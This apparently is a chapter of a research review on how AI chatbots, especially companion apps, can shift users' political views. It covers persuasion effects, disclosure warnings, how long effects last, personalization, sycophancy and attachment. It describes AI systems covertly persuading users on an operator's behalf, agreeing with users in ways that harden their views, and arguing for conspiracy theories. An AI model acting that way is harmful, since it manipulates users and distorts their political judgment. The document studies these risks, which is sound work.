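An operator may care more about what users do than about what they think. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk to an AI about either a neutral topic or one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Participants could then go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. Only those who completed every step counted as having signed.

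The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave an average of 8 pence more of their bonus to the organization behind the petition. These results are further evidence that people were not just being polite, because signing meant giving real contact details and agreeing to receive emails.

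The AI's success at changing people's opinions did not predict its success at getting them to act. Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the correlation between the two effects was close to zero (0.05). Of eight strategies, providing facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a mixture of all the strategies.

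Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who already did. This suggests that a companion could sometimes influence an election more by getting sympathetic users to vote than by converting opponents. Similarly, canvassers who failed to change votes in 2016 still raised turnout in North Carolina.

Signing a petition takes a minute, however, and nobody in these experiments had to register to vote, queue or choose who should govern. In the contest with human experts, participants could also donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, though the stakes were again low. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

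### Warnings and disclosure

A short warning can remove about half the effect. Orchinik and Rand showed some of their 3,208 American participants a paragraph before they talked to an AI. It explained that people can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 59%). Adding which side the AI would take made no detectable difference. The warning didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

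Telling people only that they are talking to an AI does not make the AI less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this with 1,500 British adults in July 2026, a week before the European Union began to require chatbot providers to inform users that they are dealing with an AI. People moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. They learned nothing new from the label, because at least 98% of people in every group knew that they were talking to an AI, as users of companion apps do.

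A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their views moved by only 6.3 points. They also reported arguing against the chatbot more, rated it as colder and more manipulative, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

Suspicion of political bias has a smaller effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans to discuss with ChatGPT an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. People who saw this message changed their minds 28% less than those who saw no message, and 22% gave up the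 belief entirely, compared with 34% of those who saw no message. They also wrote more and argued harder, which fits Tomaino's idea that arguing back protects people.

All of these warnings came moments before a single conversation about politics. Someone who uses a companion every day might read one when they install the app and forget it by the next election. A warning that appears every evening might also become less effective, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people could get used to it. Disclosure also relies on the operator to describe its instructions truthfully, and an operator that wants to influence users in secret has a strong reason not to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit.

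## How fast the effects fade and whether they add up

A companion can return to a subject as often as its operator likes. This helps the operator only if part of each conversation's effect lasts until the next one, and the next one still adds something. In several studies, roughly a third to three-fifths of the effect remained after about a month, but researchers have hardly tested how much a second conversation adds.

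### What is left after a month or more

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, around 40% of the effect of discussing British policies with GPT-4o remained after a month. Effects on candidate preferences seem to fade slightly faster. In the American part of Lin and colleagues' election study, an AI moved people by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that, or about 1 point, remained 41 days later, according to a referee in the published *Peer Review File*.

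Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that the effect faded more slowly in an experiment with 5,198 Americans, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. An AI argued that unauthorized immigrants should be eligible for lower university fees, and participants rated three related policies on five-point scales. The AI initially moved their average rating by 0.36 points, and 0.21 points of that shift remained five weeks later (interval 0.14 to 0.27). On a 100-point scale, the effect fell from about 9 points to 5. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case had almost the same effect at both times.

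The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

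| Study | Persuader | Time since the conversation or video | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, British policies | AI | 1 month | 36% and 42%, in two sets of conversations |
| *Peer Review File*, American candidates | AI | 41 days | about 34% |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | AI | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | Video of a teacher | 5 weeks | 56% |
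| Hackenburg and colleagues, contest on British policies | AI | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, contest on British policies | Humans | 5–10 months | 5% |

Given the margins of error, the 57% could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, and the 14% from about 3% to 26%. Still, these results don't suggest that changes in people's views fade unusually fast or slowly when an AI caused them. In the contest, the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, though there was reason to expect its effect to fade faster. The AI's long, rapid messages leave little time to think of objections, and opinions formed with less thought tend not to last.

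*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) also found an effect after a month. In a six-minute conversation, a chatbot tried to move 811 Americans towards the middle position on aid to Ukraine. It reduced polarization by about 20 percentage points compared with a control chatbot, and the difference was still statistically significant 29 days later. But Walter had instructed the control chatbot to leave people more confident in their existing opinions, so some of the difference may have come from the control group.

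AI persuasion may have a longer-lasting effect on belief in conspiracy theories than on other political views. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that talking to GPT-4 Turbo weakened conspiracy beliefs by around 20% and that the effect lasted more than two months, according to *Just Asking Questions* (2025). A conspiracy theory is a claim about facts, so someone who learns why it is wrong may have no reason to believe it again. By contrast, someone an AI persuades to support a rent cap can gradually return to opposing it as they remember their original reasons.

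Studies with shorter follow-ups had mixed results. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that in an experiment with 400 people, talking to an AI made participants more willing than a control group to admit that they might be wrong. The difference had not shrunk two weeks later. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that after two weeks, one of two shifts in moral outlook had partly faded and the other had not detectably changed. Neither study measured political views. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that when OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice on more than 3,800 people, the effect of a conversation was only 0.8% a week later.

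Fading also seems to slow over time. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months, and 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.1. The contest's follow-up found 1.9 points, and even the bottom of its interval is above 0.1. A small part of the change may therefore last, as it did with deep canvassing, where about 70% of a much smaller effect remained after four and a half months. The comparison over time combines experiments with different AI models and issues, though, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the long follow-up.

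### Dropout and remembered answers

Many participants never answer the later survey. About 66% answered it in Chen and colleagues' experiment, 70% in Walter's and 69% in the contest. A referee asked Lin and colleagues how many participants had dropped out after a month.

Dropout can distort estimates of how much of an effect lasts, even when equal numbers leave the treatment and control groups. Suppose half the participants are easy to persuade, and they move 16 points at first and keep 6. The other half move 4 points and keep 1. On average, people move 10 points and keep 3.5, so true retention is 35%. Now suppose everyone in the first half returns for the follow-up but only 40% of the second half do. The average remaining effect among those who return is 4.6 points. A researcher who divides this by the original 10 will report 46% retention.

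Calculating both effects from only the people who came back fixes this. In this example, those people moved 12.6 points at first, so the share of the effect that lasted is 4.6 ÷ 12.6, or 36%, which is close to the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in the contest. They also found that people were equally likely to return whether they had talked to an AI or a human, and that the AI's lead remained after adjusting for possible differences in who dropped out.

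Remembered answers are harder to deal with. Someone who recalls moving to 70 may answer 70 again to seem consistent, which would make the effect look more durable than it is. They might instead recall the 60 they gave before the conversation and return to it. Participants may also recognize the study and give the answer they think the researchers want.

Walter tried to prevent this by making the follow-up look like a separate study, with a different researcher account, a new layout and unrelated questions. The effect persisted, which suggests that participants weren't just trying to be consistent. Memory is also unlikely to explain the contest's results, since few people would remember a number on a 100-point scale for ten months.

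### How repeated conversations might add up

Suppose a companion argues for a rent cap once a month. Each conversation moves the user 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. The shift is 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 14 points after the second conversation and 10 + 0.4 × 14 = 15.6 after the third. It levels off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, where as much fades in a month as a conversation adds. Just before each new conversation, the shift is down to about 7 points, so an operator would want the last conversation to take place right before polling day.

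If the 4 points that survive the first month are instead permanent, each conversation leaves another 4 points behind, and the shift after a year of monthly conversations is 54 points, unless the user reaches the end of the scale first. But if the companion has nothing new to say, a second conversation might only remind the user of the first and bring the shift back up to 10.

The table shows the shift, in points, immediately after each conversation. The row for a small permanent part assumes that 14% of each effect is permanent, as in the contest's long follow-up, and that the rest fades fast enough that 40% of the original effect, including the permanent part, remains after a month.

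| Assumption | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 6th | 12th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated arguments add nothing new | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40% of the total survives each month | 10 | 14 | 15.6 | 16.6 | 16.7 |
| 14% is permanent and the rest fades | 10 | 14 | 16.2 | 20.7 | 29.1 |
| The 40% left after a month is permanent | 10 | 14 | 18 | 30 | 54 |

Researchers can't tell the four rows apart from a single conversation and one follow-up a month later, because all four predict 4 points at that time. Adding a second conversation would show whether repetition adds anything, but the other three rows would still predict the same result. To separate those, researchers would need at least a third conversation or a second follow-up. For example, two months after a single conversation, 1.6 points would be left if the effect faded steadily, and 4 if the remainder were permanent.

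The larger numbers in the table all assume that the twelfth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is hard to believe. If 40% of an effect survives a month, about 97% survives each day. A companion that added 10 points every evening would eventually move its user by more than 300 points on a 100-point scale, so conversations close together must add much less than 10 points each. Later conversations also add less because someone who has already moved most of the way towards the AI's position can't move much further.

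The contest gives a rough idea of how quickly the returns from extra claims diminish. At full speed, the AI made 37 checkable claims, against 12 when slowed down, and moved people about 4 points further. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, each doubling of the number of claims adds roughly the same amount of persuasion. At that rate, going from 37 claims to 74 would add between 2 and 3 points. If a second conversation full of new facts works like a longer first one, it would add those 2 or 3 points rather than another 13. It could add more if the user has had a month to think or has forgotten some of what the AI told them.

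New facts may matter more than longer conversations. In experiments on conspiracy theories, *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that halving the length of the AI's responses, or replacing the conversation with a single tailored message, did not substantially weaken the effect, but forbidding factual evidence and arguments did. A companion that repeats its three best points about rent caps every month would probably have an effect close to the top row of the table. One that finds new evidence each time and ties it to something in the news could shift views more, but on most issues it would run out of strong arguments well before the year was over.

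### Studies with several sessions

No experiment seems to have measured well whether the effects add up. Such an experiment would need several persuasive conversations on the same issue, a control group, and a measure of the view itself each time. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) called for studies that track whether effects persist, strengthen or decay, and Hackenburg and colleagues still list repeated conversations as a question for future research. Many of their participants had several conversations, but within each study every conversation was about a different policy.

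The closest attempt is *Talk2AI*, a dataset by Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026). In the spring of 2025, 770 Italian adults talked to the same AI model once a week for four weeks, each time about the same topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation). Each session lasted ten rounds, after which participants rated from 1 to 100 how far the conversation had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original arguments.

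These ratings can't show whether the effects added up. Someone who reports a change of 20 every week may have moved steadily in one direction, moved back and forth, or reported the same change four times. The AI had instructions to point out fallacies and keep to the topic, but not to argue for a particular position, so views had no fixed direction in which to accumulate. The study also had no control group. Only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered ended up in the final data, and people willing to argue with a chatbot for four straight weeks may be unusually interested in what it says.

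In the longest experiment with a control group, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), eight weeks of covert arguments from a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one overt conversation. But the chatbot argued only when the subject came up, so the effect could be small because it argued too seldom or too gently, rather than because repeated arguments don't add up.

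### Corrections and opposing arguments

A quick correction can completely undo an AI's influence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued that the theory was true. Their belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. In a second conversation, an AI told them that the first conversation had misled them and rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it started. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

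An operator's opponents could rarely correct a companion's claims this quickly or completely. In the experiment, the correction arrived within minutes, and it could address every false claim because the researchers had the full conversation. Nobody outside the company would know what a companion had told a particular user last month. After a month, the user might also have forgotten the claims but kept the opinion. The experiment didn't test a delayed correction.

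It also worked on falsehoods. When Costello and colleagues instructed the AI to use only accurate arguments, the AI raised belief in the conspiracy theories by just 4.6 points, because there is little true evidence for most of them. There is plenty of true evidence both for and against a rent cap. A companion could argue for one side with accurate but selective facts, and a critic would then have no false claims to correct and would have to make a better case for the other side.

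The retention figures already reflect ordinary opposing arguments, since participants read the news and talked to friends in the weeks before each follow-up. About the same share of the AI's effect remained for opinions of presidential candidates, whom people constantly hear attacked, as for opinions of British policies that few people discuss. This is only a loose comparison between two studies, but it suggests that much of the fading happens without anyone arguing back. In the Miami canvassing experiment, an attack advertisement also lowered support for the law among everyone without reducing the effect of the conversation.

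Whoever speaks first may also make later messages less effective. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), people whom an AI had talked out of conspiracy theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 were later less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second. The paper calls its evidence for this carry-over suggestive, and much weaker than its evidence for the original effect. If the carry-over also occurs in ordinary politics, a companion that talks to its users every day could often answer an opponent's argument before users hear it.

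## Personalization and agreement with the user

A companion that someone talks to every day learns things a canvasser wouldn't usually know, such as what they earn, who in the family is ill and which politicians they can't stand. "Personalization" can mean at least three things, and not all of them help an operator who wants to change the user's political views. An AI can tailor its arguments, using personal data to choose the ones most likely to work on a particular user. It can remember earlier chats and draw on them in later answers. It can also agree, adapting what it says to what the user already thinks. Tailoring and memory might strengthen an argument, but agreement can undermine the operator's aim, because an AI that adopts the user's position has stopped arguing for the operator's.

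### Tailoring arguments to personal data

In the largest test of personalization, part of their experiments on British policies, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some AIs information about the person they were talking to. This added an average of 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the roughly 9 points that a whole conversation moved people. They used three methods, and none added more than 1 point in any experiment. The simplest was to put the person's starting opinion, and their written reasons for it, into the AI's instructions. The researchers also trained models on data that included these answers and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. Finally, they trained a second model to use all of this information when choosing between possible replies.

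The AIs without the data could still respond to what people told them, so much of the same information may have come out anyway. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* by having some participants only read a message. GPT-4 argued against the existing views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their own politics into the classroom. Some people read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had written using their demographic and political characteristics. Both kinds of message moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with no detectable difference between them. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more, so they would have missed a benefit as small as 0.43 points.

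Argyle and colleagues also tested a style that might suit a companion, the "motivational interview" that therapists use. The AI offered no arguments and encouraged people to find their own reasons for changing their minds. This was often the least persuasive approach, and it had no significant effect on views on immigration.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues found a larger benefit in a 2025 debate experiment. GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, according to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026). *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion. If a human debater persuades 30 people in 100, the odds are 30 to 70, and an 81.2% increase in those odds means persuading about 44.

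This figure compares GPT-4 plus personal data with a human, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 would have had without the data. That advantage can be large, as the contest between AI and human persuaders showed. Isolating the benefit of the data requires comparing the same AI with and without them, and the large experiments that did so found little or no benefit.

Argyle and colleagues' results count against another possibility, that personal data help most when the AI has little chance to learn about someone during the conversation. The AI couldn't learn anything about people through the written messages in their study, and the data still didn't help.

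All of this evidence concerns facts that fit on a questionnaire. Knowing that someone is a 45-year-old Conservative reveals little about why they oppose a rent cap. But they might have told a companion that their daughter has just moved back home because she couldn't afford her flat. Argyle and colleagues suggest that information that is hard to obtain could matter more than the information they used, or that personal knowledge works only through a bond between two people. There is little evidence for either idea yet, but both apply more to companions than to campaign messages.

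### What memory changes

The best evidence on memory comes from real ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked each user's own account about the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. It asked the same questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies, not told whether memory was on, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

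Asking everything twice was important because ChatGPT rarely words an answer the same way again. The difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without it was 0.12 SD larger than the difference between two answers without memory, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale. Memory also moved answers 0.10 SD towards the user's own party, so a Democrat and a Republican asking the same question would get answers that differ by an extra 0.2 points or less.

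The judges found that ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since their tone and sources hardly changed. These preliminary results may understate personalization a little, because a chatbot can often see a user's name and rough location even with memory off.

CITP didn't measure whether ChatGPT's answers changed users' opinions, but the effect is probably tiny. Suppose an answer with a slant rating of 3 persuades as well as a conversation with an AI that is trying to persuade, and moves the reader 10 points. If the effect is proportional to the slant, an extra 0.1 in the rating would move the reader about 0.3 points, usually further in the direction they already lean.

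Memory seems to have more effect on how readily an AI sides with the user in personal matters. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 American students and used them to generate new answers to requests for advice. Giving the model a memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.

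On politics, the models moved towards the user's viewpoint only when they could infer it. Claude inferred the politics of 45% of participants somewhat accurately, and GPT-4.1 Mini those of 71%. When a model inferred someone's views correctly, that person rated its political explanations 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to their own perspective on a four-point scale. Users don't have to state their politics for a model to infer them. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT remarks from three invented people and found that it inferred their leanings from stored memories much as it did from explicit custom instructions.

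Agreement can be far stronger when a user argues with the chatbot. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had another AI play five kinds of voter, from far left to far right, and discuss immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok. The chatbots moved towards the simulated voter's view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and somewhat more as a conversation went on. However, the AI playing the voters was instructed to keep trying to win the chatbot over, which few real users would do so persistently, and it also judged when it had succeeded.

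The chatbots also recommended different news outlets to different kinds of voters. These recommendations may matter more than the agreement itself if users keep following those outlets, as people on X kept following the accounts its algorithm had recommended.

People who use a chatbot for company may get more agreement than people who use it to look things up, because telling a companion about your day involves making a lot of statements. The UK government's AI Security Institute found almost no sycophancy in three models when users asked questions, but sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher when users expressed the same idea as a statement.

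### When the user changes the AI's position

An AI that starts out arguing for the operator's side may change its position during the conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues told GPT-4o to take the opposite side from each participant on one of 50 controversial topics. The two debated for at least ten minutes. The researchers then had the AI rate its agreement with the statement, given the conversation, on the same scale the participant used. The table gives the average size of the change on a five-point scale, regardless of direction.

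| Group | People's movement | AI's movement |
|---|---|---|
| Read an opposing statement, no debate | 0.75 | none |
| Debated an AI without personal information | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated an AI with personal information | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated the AI didn't change their answers significantly more than people who had only read a statement. The gap between person and AI still narrowed from about 3.5 points to 1.7, mainly because the AI moved towards the middle.

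Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalization made both the participants and the AI shift their positions more. With only about 80 people in each group, both differences could easily be due to chance. Still, the result is a reason for caution about expecting personal information to make an AI more persuasive, since it may also give the AI more reasons to concede. Stance changes by either side were most likely after a participant told a personal story, which companion users often do.

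An operator could probably prevent much of this drift with firmer instructions or training. The AIs in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments evidently held their positions well enough to persuade people. But those conversations were short, and a companion would have to keep disagreeing for months with someone it otherwise tries to please.

### Whether agreement hardens views

An AI's agreement might make people more extreme, even if it also stops the AI from converting anyone. Steve Rathje and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, some with one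 instructed to affirm their views, and some with one instructed to question them. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

People who talked to the affirming chatbots became more extreme and more certain, while the questioning chatbots had the opposite effect. The third experiment tested facts and validation separately and found that one-sided facts caused most of the increase in extremity and certainty, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants preferred the affirming chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the questioning ones as highly biased. Users may therefore be least suspicious of a companion when it presents only one side of the evidence.

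Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard chatbots on political attitudes, and that even the specially instructed ones shifted attitudes only some of the time.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how one-sided evidence can mislead even someone who reasons well. Suppose a woman is 60% sure that rent caps reduce building, which is odds of 3 to 2. A chatbot gives her three facts, and she thinks each one is twice as likely to turn up if she is right as if she is wrong. She doubles her odds three times, to 12 to 1, which makes her 92% sure. But if the chatbot chose the facts because they supported her view, and could have found three such facts whether or not she was right, she should still be 60% sure.

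Agreement can also change how people judge their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI about a personal conflict made them less willing to take responsibility and make amends. This is a larger concern for friendships than for elections. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison was with an AI designed to avoid sycophancy, so it doesn't show the effect relative to talking to no AI.

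In a preprint with 1,968 participants, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told GPT-4 either to strengthen or to weaken people's stated views on subjects such as housing, immigration and the economy. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that the AI could make anyone more confident.

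Both teams asked how sure people were, so differences in measurement don't fully explain the conflict with Rathje's results. The older GPT-4 may have mentioned the other side's arguments even when it was meant to be supportive, which would fit Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts account for most of the effect. Many participants may also have started out so confident that their confidence had little room to rise. Neither explanation has been tested. Until someone runs both sets of instructions on the same models and topics, hardening is a plausible risk with mixed evidence.

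Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment gives another reason for doubt. They had 1,500 people make decisions from a set of 30, mostly economic but some about redistribution and public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI. The ordinary AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 SD closer together.

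The AI probably moderated people's choices because even a flattering answer contained something useful they hadn't considered. When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, it moderated people's choices less, but those choices were still no more polarized than without an AI. Of 249 experts who predicted the results, 82% had expected the ordinary AI to polarize people. They may still be right about abortion or gun control, where people have already heard most of the arguments and care more about which side they are on.

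People looking up facts may be harder to influence this way. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people researched issues that concerned British voters. Those whose chatbot was told to be sycophantic or persuasive formed much the same beliefs as those who used an ordinary one.

### Which way an uninstructed companion pushes

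Most companions have no political instructions, but they can still influence people who bring up politics. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared this influence with that of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens is surveyed before and after reading balanced briefing material, discussing it in small groups and questioning experts who disagree with each other. The result suggests what the public might think if it had time to study the issue.

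The researchers asked 4,088 Americans about 65 proposals from four earlier polls, on subjects such as tax, energy, voting rules and how AI chatbots should behave. Three-quarters of them, chosen at random, discussed one topic with one of six leading models, which had no instructions to take a side. These discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the participants in this group said the discussion had changed their views. The others talked to a chatbot about travel.

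On the proposals about American politics, people's answers moved by an average of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 10. This figure isn't comparable to the 9-point effect of an AI that is trying to persuade, because it counts movement in both directions, including people who just answered a little differently the second time. Average opinion, a more useful measure, tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, while the control group showed no such pattern. An uninstructed AI therefore seems to push people roughly where informed discussion would, at least on these topics.

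However, the AI conversations left the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican practically unchanged (+0.03 points), whereas the polls had shrunk it by 0.31 points. The overall spread of opinions grew slightly after the conversations, but not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx suggest sycophancy as a possible reason people didn't move closer together, but they didn't test this. A simpler possible reason is that chatbot users don't meet people from the other party in person.

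The six models had very similar effects, though people liked some much more than others. If the models share a lean, switching to another company's assistant won't protect a user from it, and the lean could shift public opinion without any operator intending it to. Half of the experiment's 12 topics concerned chatbots rather than ordinary politics, and the researchers left out immigration because too much had changed since the polls.

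Chatbots can also influence political views when they answer questions that don't seem political. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes research in which a chatbot's answer to a neutral question about a historical event affected readers' views. Summaries with a deliberately conservative slant mainly influenced people who already leaned conservative, so they reinforced opinions more than they changed them.

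### When knowing the user helps an operator

An operator that wants all its users to move in the same direction gains little from a companion that agrees with everyone. Suppose half the users rate a rent cap at 30 out of 100 and the other half rate it at 70. If the companion pushes each person 3 points further the way they already lean, the two groups end up at 27 and 73. The average is still 50, and a referendum would probably have the same result.

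Selective agreement would work better. The operator could have the companion reinforce the views of users who agree with the operator and argue with the rest. If each group moves 3 points towards the operator's side, they end up at 33 and 73, and the average rises to 53. Personal knowledge is useful mainly for identifying which group a user belongs to, which a companion will often know after months of conversation.

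Reinforcing supporters is probably the easier half of this plan. They enjoy the conversation, are unlikely to notice a bias they share, and may need only a little encouragement to act, like the supporters in the petition experiments. Arguing with opponents risks losing them as users and goes against these models' tendency to agree with users.

Personalization would most help a companion convert a user who is undecided or badly informed about something they care about. A companion might learn that a loyal supporter of one party relies on a benefit that the party plans to cut, and mention the plan at the right moment. The standard tailoring experiments hardly test this, because they gave the AI a person's age and party but nothing close to what a companion could learn from hearing that person's worries for a year.

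## Attachment and trust

Barnes's argument assumes that a companion can gain a friend's influence by becoming something like a friend. This requires that people form bonds with chatbots and that those bonds make the chatbots' political arguments more effective. Month-long randomized trials have tested whether people form such bonds. Almost all the evidence on whether bonds make the arguments more effective comes from people who had started using the chatbot only minutes earlier.

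### How attached people become

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, quote a blogger who unexpectedly fell in love with a chatbot and felt "emotionally hijacked". They argue that a relationship with an AI matters if the user perceives one, whether or not the AI feels anything. They also argue that people are more likely to perceive one when the AI remembers them and would be hard to replace. The blogger's account shows that such bonds exist, but not how common they are or how much the chatbot's behaviour contributes to them.

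Kirk and colleagues measured attachment and trust in two trials with 3,534 British adults, published in December 2025. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. In both trials, the researchers randomly chose how warmly the AI behaved, whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the AI could remember earlier conversations.

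The researchers set the AI's warmth with a steering vector instead of written instructions. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms in stages, and a steering vector is an extra list added at a particular stage. The researchers trained theirs on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm, relationship-seeking reply with a cool, formal one. Adding the vector makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes formal ones more likely. Adding it at half strength has a milder effect.

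The trials used five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At 0, the model (Llama 3.1 70B) behaved as it normally would. At the warm settings, it joked, expressed emotions, talked about itself and claimed to have had experiences of its own. The settings largely held when simulated users asked for a friendlier or more businesslike style. The steered model's warmth changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models following written instructions.

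The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones, and personal conversations with political ones, over the four weeks. Differences are in points on 0-to-100 scales.

| Rating | Warm minus cold | Personal minus political |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
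| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Warmth causes some attachment, but its appeal faded with repeated use. In the first session, people found warm AIs 11 points more engaging than cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm AIs and partly because they came to enjoy the cold ones more.

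Participants grew more attached even as the appeal declined. Each week, they rated how sad they were that their conversations were over. Sadness was 6 points higher with warm AIs and rose by about 2 points a week on average, slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Participants also felt less understood by the AI as the month went on.

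Greater warmth didn't always produce more attachment. Engagement, attachment and the sense that the AI was a friend all peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5, and people were less drawn to the warmest model. The researchers rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their +0.28 setting. An operator using an ordinary assistant could therefore add only a little warmth before people became less drawn to it.

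Memory made surprisingly little difference to how people felt about the AI. People whose AI had memory rated how well it remembered them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 among those whose AI had none. But memory didn't make the AI more engaging or likeable, and it moved people only 3 points towards seeing the AI as a friend. When the AI had no memory, people rated warm models 13 points more personalized than cold ones.

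Most of these bonds were weak. Average ratings for sadness, reliance and feeling understood were between 42 and 50, where 50 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing. At the end, participants could spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds were about half as high after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye even then, so many of the goodbyes may have been out of politeness.

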